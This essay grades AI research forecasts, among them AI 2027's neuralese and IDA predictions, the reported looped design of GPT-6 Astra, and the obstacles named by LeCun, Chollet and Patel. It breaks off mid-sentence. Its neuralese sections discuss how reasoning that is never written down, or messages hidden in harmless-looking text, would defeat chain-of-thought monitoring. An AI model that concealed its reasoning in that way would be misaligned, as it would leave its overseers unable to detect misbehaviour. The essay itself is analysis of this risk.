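The two-year scorecard, from June 2026, rated three of eight predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. AGI by 2027 was one of the open predictions because no one had yet shown that AI could carry out research from start to finish on its own. That grade may be out of date, because METR judged in November that AI help had probably caused much of the recent speed-up at Anthropic.

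None of the eight entries is specifically about memory, longer thinking or computer use, so the scorecard leaves out most of the forecast about research directions. The scorecard's author admits that concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, which favours numerical trends.

The scorecard graded as wrong the prediction that open models would fall behind as companies kept their best methods secret. It put leading open models only three to six months behind the best proprietary ones. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after o1. Aschenbrenner had foreseen the importance of the method behind these models but not how quickly competitors would reproduce it.

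AI did much of this grading. Harris writes that Claude, Anthropic's model, did the substantive analysis and that Google's Gemini criticised it in two rounds. Claude also helped research and draft the scorecard. A model can check many claims quickly, but one that relies on web searches may repeat whichever verdict is most common online. Both models were also helping to assess the progress of the companies that made them.

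People still had to correct the results. Harris added a section on competition with China after a commenter pointed out that this competition was central to the essay. The scorecard's author drew on both earlier evaluations, so the three are not three independent checks.

### Kokotajlo's "notes to self"

Daniel Kokotajlo's blog post *What 2026 Looks Like* is a better test of direction forecasting because he wrote it in 2021, about three years before o1. It describes year by year how he expected AI to develop. According to *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026), he wrote it alone at a weekend workshop.

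Kokotajlo later explained his reasoning in the Asterisk interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He began with models that predicted text well and repeatedly asked what the obvious next step would be. The first step was to retrain them to generate useful text, which gives a chatbot. The next was to train them to write a lot of text on the way to an answer, so they could make gradual progress. He called this "notes to self", which is essentially chain of thought. After that came groups of models that call on each other and review each other's work, which he called "bureaucracies" and developers now call agent frameworks.

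Nardo counts all three steps as correct. She also lists several successful numerical and commercial forecasts, including that the largest training run in 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 FLOP and that AI assistants would be widely used in 2026. Most of the failures were political or cultural. Kokotajlo expected a big surge in AI propaganda, but it was much milder than he feared. He also expected the internet to divide into separate ideological systems, which did not happen.

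Scott Alexander was even more enthusiastic in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, writing of Kokotajlo, "He got it all right" before listing exceptions. Alexander was not neutral, since he had written *AI 2027*, a newer scenario, with Kokotajlo and others. His exceptions show that Kokotajlo's dates were less reliable than the general direction of his forecast. For example, Kokotajlo expected AI to beat human players at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in late 2022.

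Like Szilard with his chain reaction, Kokotajlo could be right about "notes to self" without knowing which training procedure would make them useful. His post includes no estimate of how much training compute they would save, and it gives a single story instead of probabilities, so it can't be scored for calibration.

Kokotajlo's technical record is impressive if informed people in 2021 thought his claims were unlikely. It is less impressive if the few people who followed language models closely already thought these steps were obvious, as he now describes them. It is hard to tell which is closer to the truth without forecasts from those people at the time.

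### Would we have heard of these lists if they had failed?

People went back to Kokotajlo's post because much of it had come true. Few would have bothered to grade an obscure blog post from 2021 that had turned out wrong. This selection effect makes lists of research directions look more reliable than they are.

If enough people publish lists of research directions, one of them may look like an exceptional forecaster even if nobody in the group has any skill. Suppose 200 people each publish a list of five directions, and every direction has an independent 20 percent chance of succeeding. The chance that a particular list has at least four successes is 5 × 0.2^4 × 0.8 + 0.2^5, or about 0.7 percent. But the chance that at least one of the 200 lists has at least four successes is 1 − 0.9933^200, or about 74 percent.

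The same thing happens within a list. Reviewers of *Situational Awareness* quote the passage on millions of tokens because reasoning models followed soon after. The essay's remarks on giving models a new employee's background knowledge get less attention, although the remote worker depends on that knowledge just as much.

The success of Kokotajlo's technical forecasts is hard to explain by luck alone. He predicted a sequence of steps, each building on the last, and a random guesser would rarely get such a sequence right. But he is only one forecaster, and people noticed him after he had succeeded. Estimating how often such lists work would require collecting every list published in a given year, including the forgotten ones, and grading all their directions by the same rules.

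## Did the breakthroughs named in AI 2027 arrive?

Kokotajlo's next long forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is easier to check than his 2021 post because it names and dates two algorithmic breakthroughs. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain makes both in March 2027 with the help of thousands of copies of its own AI model. The first is "neuralese recurrence and memory", which lets a model reason at length in its internal numbers instead of in text. The second is iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a training loop in which a model learns to produce quickly what it could previously produce only with much more computation.

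AI 2027 came out in April 2025, about two years before these dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues called it their best guess at one of many possible futures. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. They gave no probability for either breakthrough, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. Any verdict is also provisional, because in December 2026 the dates are still a few months away.

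### How neuralese would work

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of several thousand numbers. After the last layer, the model chooses one token, adds it to the text and starts again from the first layer. The layers can look up some of the numbers computed for earlier tokens, but a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only as a written token. If a line of reasoning needs more successive steps than the stack provides, the model has to write down intermediate results.

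In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues compare this to a person with short-term memory loss who must keep writing notes to know what is going on. They calculate that one token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, roughly as much as one of the model's internal numbers. If the list has 5,000 numbers of 16 bits each, it holds 80,000 bits, about 4,800 times as much as the token. They put the ratio at "over 1,000 times".

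Neuralese would remove this bottleneck by feeding the whole list back into the early layers, so the model could continue a thought without writing it down. In the scenario, the model's long-term memory also consists of such lists instead of text notes. People would find these thoughts and memories very hard to read.

The calculation compares capacity, and a model may not need most of it. A token might keep the part of the result that matters and drop the rest, as a person does when writing "x = 7" after a page of algebra.

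Kokotajlo and colleagues believed that no leading company was using neuralese in April 2025, and guessed that this was because it leaves much of the hardware idle during training. When an ordinary model trains on the sentence "This is an example", it can practise predicting every word at once, because the whole sentence is already known. With neuralese, the model needs the numbers it produced for the first word before it can start on the second. They forecast that the trade-off would look much better by April 2027, because techniques would improve and more training would happen after pretraining, where the problem matters less.

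AI 2027 said that if neuralese did not arrive, models might instead learn to think in an efficient artificial language, or to hide messages in reasoning that looked harmless. It also said that the first AIs to automate AI research might still think in mostly honest English, which would make the story considerably more hopeful.

### How old was the idea?

The recurrent networks that the Transformer replaced already carried internal numbers from one word to the next, and researchers soon tried to add some of this recurrence to the Transformer. The Universal Transformer, introduced in 2018, applied the same layer repeatedly to each word. In 2016, Olah and Carter had listed varying the amount of computation per step as a promising direction.

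Two newer papers came close to what *AI 2027* describes. In 2024, Hao and colleagues at Meta trained a model to feed its internal state back in as a "continuous thought" instead of a written token. *AI 2027* reproduces a figure from their paper. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues built Huginn, a looped transformer with 3.5 billion parameters that runs a block of layers many times on the same token. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post from later that year, explains how each group avoided part of the training problem. Hao's group converted an ordinary pretrained model, and Geiping's group calculated corrections through only the last few repetitions. Neither model had especially good benchmark scores, and nobody had scaled up either method.

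Neuralese was a typical untapped direction in April 2025. AI 2027 included it, which shows that the forecasters knew the literature. Their riskier prediction was that a method which had worked only in small experiments would reach a leading model within two years.

### Who expected models to keep thinking in text?

*13 Arguments* collects six arguments for a transition to neuralese and seven against. Besides the information bottleneck, the most important argument in favor is that post-training was growing quickly. Until recently, companies had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, but the Grok 4 announcement seemed to imply that xAI had used about equal amounts for each. Neuralese is also more powerful in principle, because a model that can think in text or neuralese can use whichever suits the problem.

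One argument against neuralese is that it would slow training, because pretraining would lose its parallelism and the deeper calculation for each token would take longer. A company could therefore process less data in a training run of fixed length. Another is that there is no large collection of neuralese to learn from, while the internet has plenty of reasoning written in words. Companies also use readable reasoning to debug models and detect misuse. Finally, researchers had known for 30 years that recurrence makes training unstable, and they would probably have found an easy solution by then if there were one.

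The post's author did not reach a confident conclusion but leaned slightly more towards text than a prediction market that stood at 47 percent. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger had written the question for this market, Manifold's *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?* It asks about the first AI that can speed up AI progress by a factor of 30. Such a system would count as using text if it met two conditions:

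- **Text bottlenecks:** no chain of more than 100,000 successive operations happens without passing through something like words that a person can read.
- **Long thoughts:** the system uses at least a million successive operations to produce its answer.

The first condition does not require the words to be an honest account of the reasoning. *13 Arguments* lowers the limit to 10,000 operations, because one pass through a typical 2025 model took at most about 500. The 47 percent is weak evidence of what experts thought, since very few people had traded on the question. Another small market, Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"* (2025), gave a 70 percent chance that a leading, widely used model would be trained this way by the end of 2030. That question has a later deadline and a looser test, which is whether people can follow the model's thinking.

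In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025) predicted more definitely that language models would still use a written chain of thought at the end of 2027, because recurrent models are hard to train and expensive to run. He also expected language models to plateau, which fits poorly with the acceleration since then, but his chain-of-thought prediction could still come true.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra?

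On September 1, 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, used recurrent depth, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Companies read models' chains of thought to catch misbehavior, and they cannot do this with reasoning that a model never writes down.

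Jakub Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", so it still had to write down much of its reasoning. He did not deny that the model used recurrence. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping so that the reasoning would stay legible. Together with the leak, this makes it very likely that Astra is a looped transformer, though OpenAI's statements do not specify the number of loops.

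OpenAI rejects the description of Astra as thinking in secret. It acknowledges that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but says this was unintentional, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on September 3, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview does not mention recurrent depth.

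Three days later, in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gave three reasons why monitoring was getting harder. Models mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which developers have to supervise. They are also getting better at controlling what they write, and better pretraining has made them much smarter even without written reasoning. Looping could contribute to the last reason, but he did not list it as a cause.

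A smaller model has a much better documented design. On November 20, 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model that runs its middle layers three times for every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) says that the model uses 3.4 billion of its 26.4 billion parameters for each token, or 5.4 billion counting the repeats. The model scores 48.2 percent on DeepSWE v1.1, a coding benchmark, which is the highest score among open-weight models with fewer than 100 billion parameters.

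The company also released a research version with an adjustable number of loops. Without written reasoning, this version could handle tasks that take humans 16 seconds when it made one pass through the middle layers, and 37 seconds when it made three. On a test of step-by-step reasoning, it kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as it used in training. Its written reasoning became shorter but stayed legible. Extra loops did not improve its recall of facts, which depends mostly on the number of parameters.

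### Do a few loops count as neuralese?

Looped transformers and neuralese both let a model compute more before it writes. A looped transformer repeats some layers a fixed number of times, then chooses a token as usual. Neuralese, as *AI 2027* describes it, instead carries the internal state from one token to the next, so the hidden reasoning can grow as long as the answer.

Suppose a model has 100 layers, each with five successive operations, and produces 1,000 tokens. The table compares the longest calculation it could perform without passing intermediate results through text.

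| Design | Layers run per token | Longest calculation without text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 100 | 500 operations |
| Looped transformer, middle 60 layers run three times | 220 | 1,100 operations |
| Neuralese as in *AI 2027* | 100 | 500,000 operations |

The looped model is far below both limits, but the neuralese model is at five times Roger's limit. If one pass through GPT-4 took about 500 operations, which is a guess based on other models, Pachocki's statement implies at most about 1,000 for Astra, a tenth of the stricter limit and a hundredth of Roger's.

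Looping also avoids the training problem that Kokotajlo and colleagues described. Because the repetition happens within each token, the model can still process all the tokens of a training text at once. Looping is therefore similar to neuralese but more efficient to train, and a leading model could use it even if no one solves neuralese's training problem.

The strongest reason to count it anyway is that a company could increase the number of loops. Greenblatt worried that Astra might have a "dial" set low for now. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* estimates that a model as deep as GPT-3, with about 400 operations per pass, would need 250 loops to reach Roger's limit. By the same arithmetic, it would need 25 to reach the stricter limit. Huginn, a much smaller model, ran with up to 64 loops.

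Larger models have so far used fewer loops. According to the post's literature summary, which the AI model Claude Fable wrote, a later looped model, Ouro, used four loops, and the largest published looped model, with 20 billion parameters, used two. The post's own guess is that Astra uses three or four. These low counts suggest that hundreds of loops are not currently worth the extra compute, but nobody has published a test at the scale of a leading model.

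Counting operations may also be the wrong test. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, says that experts on the theory of circuits have told him a depth limit has to be very low before it restricts a computation much. In one set of experiments the post cites, models needed only 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of the tasks they could do without written reasoning. At that rate, doubling the depth would make those tasks about six times as long. The author warns that the experiments had several confounders and that repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. The research version of Inkling gained a factor of about 2.3 from three passes, which is useful but far from the extended private reasoning in the scenario.

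On the public evidence, Astra therefore doesn't meet the original description. Kokotajlo seems to have seen it as a step in that direction. The first report alarmed him, and after Pachocki's explanation he replied that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

### What happened to iterated distillation and amplification?

The other breakthrough, IDA, alternates between two steps. In amplification, developers let a model use far more computation than usual on a problem, for example by reasoning longer, using tools or making many attempts, and keep the best results. In distillation, they train a new model to produce results of that quality without the extra computation. They then repeat both steps with the new model.

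For example, suppose a model has a 20 percent chance per attempt of solving each math problem in a set. With ten independent attempts per problem and a reliable way to recognise a correct answer, it solves about 89 percent of them (1 − 0.8^10), using ten times the compute. If training on those solutions raises its success rate per attempt to 40 percent, the new model solves over 99 percent with ten attempts, and the developers can move on to harder problems. Without a way to recognise a correct answer, they would have to pick one of the ten attempts at random, and the original model would still solve only 20 percent.

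AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, learned in roughly this way, because the rules of Go determine who has won. STaR, a 2022 method in which a model creates its own training data, works similarly. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledged that early versions of the loop had also worked for years on math and coding. Their new prediction was that by early 2027 models would judge work without a clear right answer well enough for the loop to bring "huge returns" on many more tasks.

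This is hard to grade because companies rarely publish their training methods, and almost any reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts resembles IDA to some degree. A fair test would compare how quickly models improve at tasks that need judgment and at tasks that a program can check. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that current algorithms generally improve easily measured capabilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. That suggests OpenAI had not yet closed that gap, although the evidence is a remark in an essay rather than a measurement.

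### Is progress keeping pace with the scenario?

The group behind the scenario, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, has graded its overall speed twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened and gives each a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. The group judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule.

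The total combines very different results. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation grew more slowly than predicted. The length of coding tasks that models can complete grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace if the prediction is taken from a typical run of the original forecasting model, or 0.66 times if it is taken from the published graph, which contained an error.

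The result also depends on the method of averaging. The 15 predictions taken individually have a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, but seven of them were about computing power. The authors preferred to average over categories because they considered computing power less informative than capabilities. That choice is reasonable, and it is easier to trust from people grading their own work because it gave a less flattering result.

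By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted speed. They have since relied on a separate model to forecast dates. This pace mainly tests the scenario's trend forecasts, and neither breakthrough was due in the years it covers. As a rough correction, though, if everything in the scenario ran at that pace from April 2025 onward, the neuralese due in April 2027 would arrive between June 2027 and February 2028.

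### A verdict on the four claims

Kokotajlo and colleagues correctly predicted that leading companies would find a way to let models do more reasoning without text, but so far they have been wrong about how it would happen. In the scenario, automated researchers help make the advance, whereas looping came from published academic work. According to The Information, OpenAI's method resembles one that Geiping and colleagues had described before *AI 2027* came out.

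AI 2027 nearly named the right breakthrough. Recurrence returned, but within each token instead of between tokens, and there is no public sign that Astra has the memory made of internal numbers. A forecast of "some form of recurrence" would have been correct, but neuralese as the scenario defines it has not been publicly confirmed. For IDA, the broad method already existed, and the new part remains unconfirmed.

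If looping counts as the predicted breakthrough, it reached a leading model about seven months early; otherwise, the forecast still has about four months left.

In the scenario, the two breakthroughs help produce Agent-3, a model that codes better than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which makes algorithmic progress four times as fast. Kokotajlo and colleagues did not estimate how much of this speedup came from neuralese, so there is no exact figure to test.

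Raschka (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of puzzle solving and generalization, against 7.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's lead over other models on a broader coding index was modest. OpenAI changed many things between the two models, so these scores cannot show how much looping contributed.

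Estimates of the gain from looping itself vary. Kahn mentions studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. In a separate note, Raschka points out that running the layers twice nearly doubles the computation for each token, and that the direct saving is in memory. He calls looping a "tiny architectural tweak" and gives the example of Nanbeige 4.2, a small open-weight model that runs its 22 layers twice. Its developers found that further passes barely improved the model and made training much slower. The post on Astra's architecture quotes an estimate that running a block twice makes a model perform as if it had about 1.38 times as many parameters. A gain of that size is similar to the many small steps behind the yearly trend, and far smaller than what *AI 2027* expected from neuralese.

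## Were the obstacles that researchers named the ones that mattered?

*AI 2027* named advances that its authors expected to speed AI up. A direction forecast can also name a problem that will hold AI back, and predict that progress will stall until someone solves it. If no stall follows, there are three possible outcomes:

- The obstacle was real, and researchers solved it in the way the forecaster named.
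- The obstacle was real, and researchers solved or avoided it in another way.
- The problem is still unsolved, but progress went on around it.

Forecasters can easily be overconfident about a stall because it requires several things to be true at once. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80 percent chance that an obstacle is real, a 50 percent chance that nobody solves it within five years, and a 60 percent chance that nobody finds a way around it in that time. If these are independent, the chance of a five-year stall is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 24 percent. So a forecaster can correctly identify a weakness of current AI and still be wrong about what it will prevent.

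### LeCun's case for world models

In June 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, asked in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* how a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, when self-driving systems remain much less reliable after millions of simulated trials. He answered that people have a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next and what their actions will cause. A new driver already knows that a car will skid if it takes a bend too fast, while a system without that knowledge may have to learn it from thousands of trials.

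The paper proposes an agent made of several modules. One estimates the current state of the world, and another proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the resulting states, and a cost module rates how bad they would be. The agent adjusts the sequence to lower the predicted cost, carries out the first action, and can then plan again. The world model would learn mostly from observation. It would predict an abstract summary of the next state that leaves out details such as how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun calls this design a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

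This was an outline, not a working system. LeCun compared the task to building rockets in ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun* and said he could give the basic principles but not the details.

LeCun was more definite about what would fail. In slides for a March 2024 talk, he listed the shortcomings of language models: "no common sense, no memory, & they can't plan their answer" (LeCun, 2024). In May 2025, according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that just making them larger would never produce human-level AI. He later left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

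LeCun's claim about planning became outdated fastest. By the time OpenAI released o1-preview, less than six months after his talk, language models could plan to some extent without the separate world model he thought necessary.

LeCun has since narrowed his claim. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that language models do very well at coding and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while most information in the physical world is much harder to predict (凤凰网, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). He pointed out that no robot can yet do a task without training for it, and no car can drive itself everywhere.

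So LeCun's example from 2022 still stands, and the field has so far advanced without removing the obstacle he named. World models have not removed it either, since Tech Times reports that recent preprints from his own circle found current ones brittle. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) summarises his broadest claim as language models not leading to real intelligence, which is impossible to score without an agreed test. It would be much easier to check a claim that no system built on a language model will learn to drive from 20 hours of practice by 2030.

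### Chollet's case for new methods on ARC

François Chollet did provide a test in 2019, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require little knowledge, and memorized answers don't help because each rule is new.

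Chollet argued that a language model learns a huge number of reusable skills in training but cannot combine them into a new program for an unfamiliar task. He thought larger models would have more skills but the same weakness. He favoured program synthesis, in which a computer searches through possible programs for one that reproduces the examples given in the task.

The early scores supported him. By his account, GPT-4o reached only 5 percent, while brute-force search had reached up to 50 percent years before. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.5, though far larger, scored only about 10 percent, compared with more than 95 percent for people.

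The table shows scores on the original test and its two successors.

| Test | System | Score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | GPT-3 | 0% | Over 95% |
| | GPT-4o | 5% | |
| | GPT-4.5 | about 10% | |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | o3, medium setting | about 3% | 60% on average |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Can solve every game |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% | |
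| | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's setup | 99.9% | |

Reasoning models improved results on the original puzzles. Chollet wrote that OpenAI's o series could recombine skills, which earlier language models could not do. He describes 2024 as the year the field turned to "test-time adaptation", meaning methods that let a model adjust itself while it works on a problem. In The Decoder's summary of his view, these methods include both program synthesis and chain-of-thought generation.

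The obstacle was therefore real, and Chollet was right that more pretraining would not be enough, but developers overcame it mainly in another way. Whether he also named the solution depends on how broadly we define it, because the successful systems were still language models and searched by writing out reasoning in words. A forecaster who bet only on separate program-search systems in early 2024 would have missed the advance.

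Program search works to some extent. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a 2026 system with no neural network that solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with a neural system, it scored 31.53 percent on a competition leaderboard.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) replaced the grids with turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal, build a model of how the game behaves, and plan. This is close to what LeCun wanted world models for, although the games are far simpler than the physical world.

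Astra's two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while OpenAI's features also preserve its hidden reasoning between requests. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) compares Sol's 7.8 percent with Astra's 62.7 percent. That is probably fairer than comparing Sol's score with Astra's 99.9 percent.

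*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) overstates how much the harness contributed to Astra's higher score. Astra scored eight times as high as Sol even without OpenAI's features, and a harness can only preserve reasoning that the model has produced.

While playing games, Astra invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules and used it to plan its moves. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models. But he said that little is known about how Astra works or how robust this ability is. Astra's notes look like the symbolic models he wanted, but we cannot tell from them whether OpenAI built the kind of system he recommended.

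ARC Prize had also named an obstacle before launching the test. It expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in the games it solved. It tested about 500 members of the public for comparison. The expectation proved wrong within months. With OpenAI's features, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

According to Pixel Magazine, Chollet responded to Astra by saying that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and he moved his AGI forecast earlier. A month later, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated his older remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, which does not fit easily with his response to Astra. Nobody can check what would have happened without OpenAI, but OpenAI's models made the largest gains on his tests.

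ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals. It is already planning harder tests. New tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but if a harder one always replaces the test that AI has passed, the claim that something is still missing can never be proved wrong. A forecaster should be scored on the test that existed when the forecast was made.

### Patel's case for continual learning

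Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, described a different obstacle in a post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to use language models for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. The models did these tasks moderately well but, unlike his human editors, did not improve with practice. He concluded that AI could not replace most office workers without continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience on the job.

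A model can pick up a user's preferences during a session, but it loses them when the session ends. Saving a written summary preserves only some of what the model learned. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would often undo an improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. To train a model further with reinforcement learning, developers would have to build a practice environment for each small part of a job. Patel saw no obvious way to add human-like learning to current models.

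Patel gave dates and odds, so his forecast is easier to score than LeCun's or Chollet's. He gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. He thought less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped in 2025.

An *AI 2027* co-author replied that he expected continual learning by the end of 2028, also with even odds. He thought AI would by then speed up research so much that an advance that felt four years away would arrive within the year. The two forecasters largely agreed about the obstacle, but their dates differed because they expected different rates of algorithmic progress.

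Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, thought AI's difficulty with learning on the job was a matter of degree. He attributed it to AI being bad at judging its own work and learning too little from each example, and he thought both weaknesses were shrinking. He expected AI to fully automate AI research before it matched the best people at learning from few examples. He thought developers could compensate with more data, practice environments and compute, then copy the trained model as many times as they liked.

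Greenblatt supported this with a rough calculation. A human lifetime of learning takes perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and he expected training runs to reach 10^27 FLOP soon, or about 3,300 lifetimes. If a model could learn as efficiently as a person using similar compute, it would very quickly become far more capable than any person. He inferred that such learning must either arrive late or need more compute for each example.

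In December 2025, Patel predicted that companies would release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that it would be real progress. He thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast. In the same essay, quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he argued that AI companies were paying for special training in web browsers and Excel, which would be pointless if models could soon learn such things by themselves. This is some evidence about what the companies expected, but Greenblatt's reply suggests another explanation, that teaching a skill once and copying it may be more efficient than having every copy learn it on the job.

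It is too early to judge the dates Patel predicted. Benchmark scores have risen faster since his June post, at least at Anthropic, so the obstacle he named did not stall progress in general. But Patel was writing about jobs, and a high benchmark score does not show that a model can learn an employer's preferences over six months.

ARC Prize's experiment supports a narrower version of his argument. At its low reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5 percent when it could keep only its own notes and 98.0 percent with OpenAI's features. Losing context greatly reduced performance, as Patel had found with summaries. In these games, however, developers prevented most of that loss by preserving the model's reasoning, without giving it a new way to learn.

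The second obstacle Patel named was computer use. Training is slow when a model must work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and there is no huge collection of recorded computer use to learn from. Two Anthropic researchers had told him to expect reliable agents by the end of 2026, including agents that could do his taxes, but he bet against it.

In September 2026, Raschka wrote that computer use was what most set Astra apart from other models, but that it usually didn't feel fully mature yet. He mentioned tax returns as a future use. He also cited reports that OpenAI had bought tens of thousands of Macs for reinforcement learning, which would let models generate the missing experience themselves. Patel had considered a similar solution, with models practising on simple interfaces they had built, but doubted it would be easy.

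### OpenAI's requests from 2018

LeCun, Chollet and Patel each focused on one main weakness. In January 2018, OpenAI published a broader list, "Requests for Research 2.0", for newcomers to the field and practitioners who wanted to improve their skills. It contained two warm-up exercises that already had solutions and seven requests, which OpenAI rated for difficulty.

| Request | Difficulty (out of 5) | What OpenAI asked for |
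|---|---|---|
| Multiplayer Snake | 2 | An agent that learns the game by self-play |
| Parameter averaging | 3 | A study of how several copies of a learning agent can share what they learn |
| Transfer between games | 3 | A measurement of how much pretraining on ten Atari games helps with an eleventh |
| Linear attention | 3 | A cheaper form of attention that predicts text equally well |
| Learned data augmentation | 3 | A test of whether a model can create useful variations of its training examples |
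| Regularization in reinforcement learning | 4 | A study of methods that prevent overfitting, or learning the training examples too narrowly |
| Olympiad inequalities | 5 | A program that solves a large fraction of these competition problems |

Most of these requests are hard to grade as solved or unsolved. A careful study of parameter averaging, regularization, learned data augmentation or transfer between games would fulfil the request even if the method turned out to be useless. Even a good Snake player would mainly show that a known method worked on one more game.

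The request for linear attention has a clearer target. OpenAI wanted it to match an ordinary Transformer without many more parameters, and warned that this might be impossible. In ordinary attention, the work for each new token grows with the length of the text before it. Linear attention replaces the growing record of earlier tokens with a running summary of fixed size, so the model can work like a recurrent network. Some later language models combine linear and ordinary attention layers. The idea is therefore useful, but the mixture suggests that linear attention alone cannot yet fully replace ordinary attention.

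The olympiad request was the hardest on the list, as Rute (2019) noted in *Inequalities*, a chat among people working on AI for the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI suggested collecting a dataset of inequalities and writing a program to solve them. OpenAI was unsure whether machine learning would help, except perhaps by reducing the number of possible steps the program had to consider.

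In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It worked under the same time limits as human contestants, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying the result did not come from a "narrow, task-specific methodology". The Decoder describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning system developed with reinforcement learning.

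OpenAI had therefore chosen a problem that AI could eventually solve, but the solution took seven and a half years and did not follow OpenAI's suggestion. Winning a gold medal on six problems from across mathematics does not directly test a model's skill with inequalities, but it goes well beyond what the request was meant to achieve. Work on a specialised inequality solver would probably have contributed little to this result.

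The list included none of the largest advances of the following years, such as training ever larger models on internet text, the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data, or reinforcement learning that teaches a language model to reason. The nearest item was transfer between games. OpenAI asked researchers to train a generative model, such as a Transformer, on ten games, fine-tune it on another, and find out how large the model had to be for pretraining to help. The GPT models used a very similar recipe, with text instead of games. OpenAI released the first of them about five months later.

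That near miss is hard to interpret. A reader could have learned from the list that pretraining a Transformer was worth trying, but not that text was the best data to try it on. OpenAI may also have kept its most promising ideas for its own staff. It wanted problems that outsiders could enjoy working on, and it never claimed that these seven would matter most.

The Computing Community Consortium, which represents computing researchers in the United States, published a list in July 2025 that people can check later. Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, describe six possible successors to the current approach:

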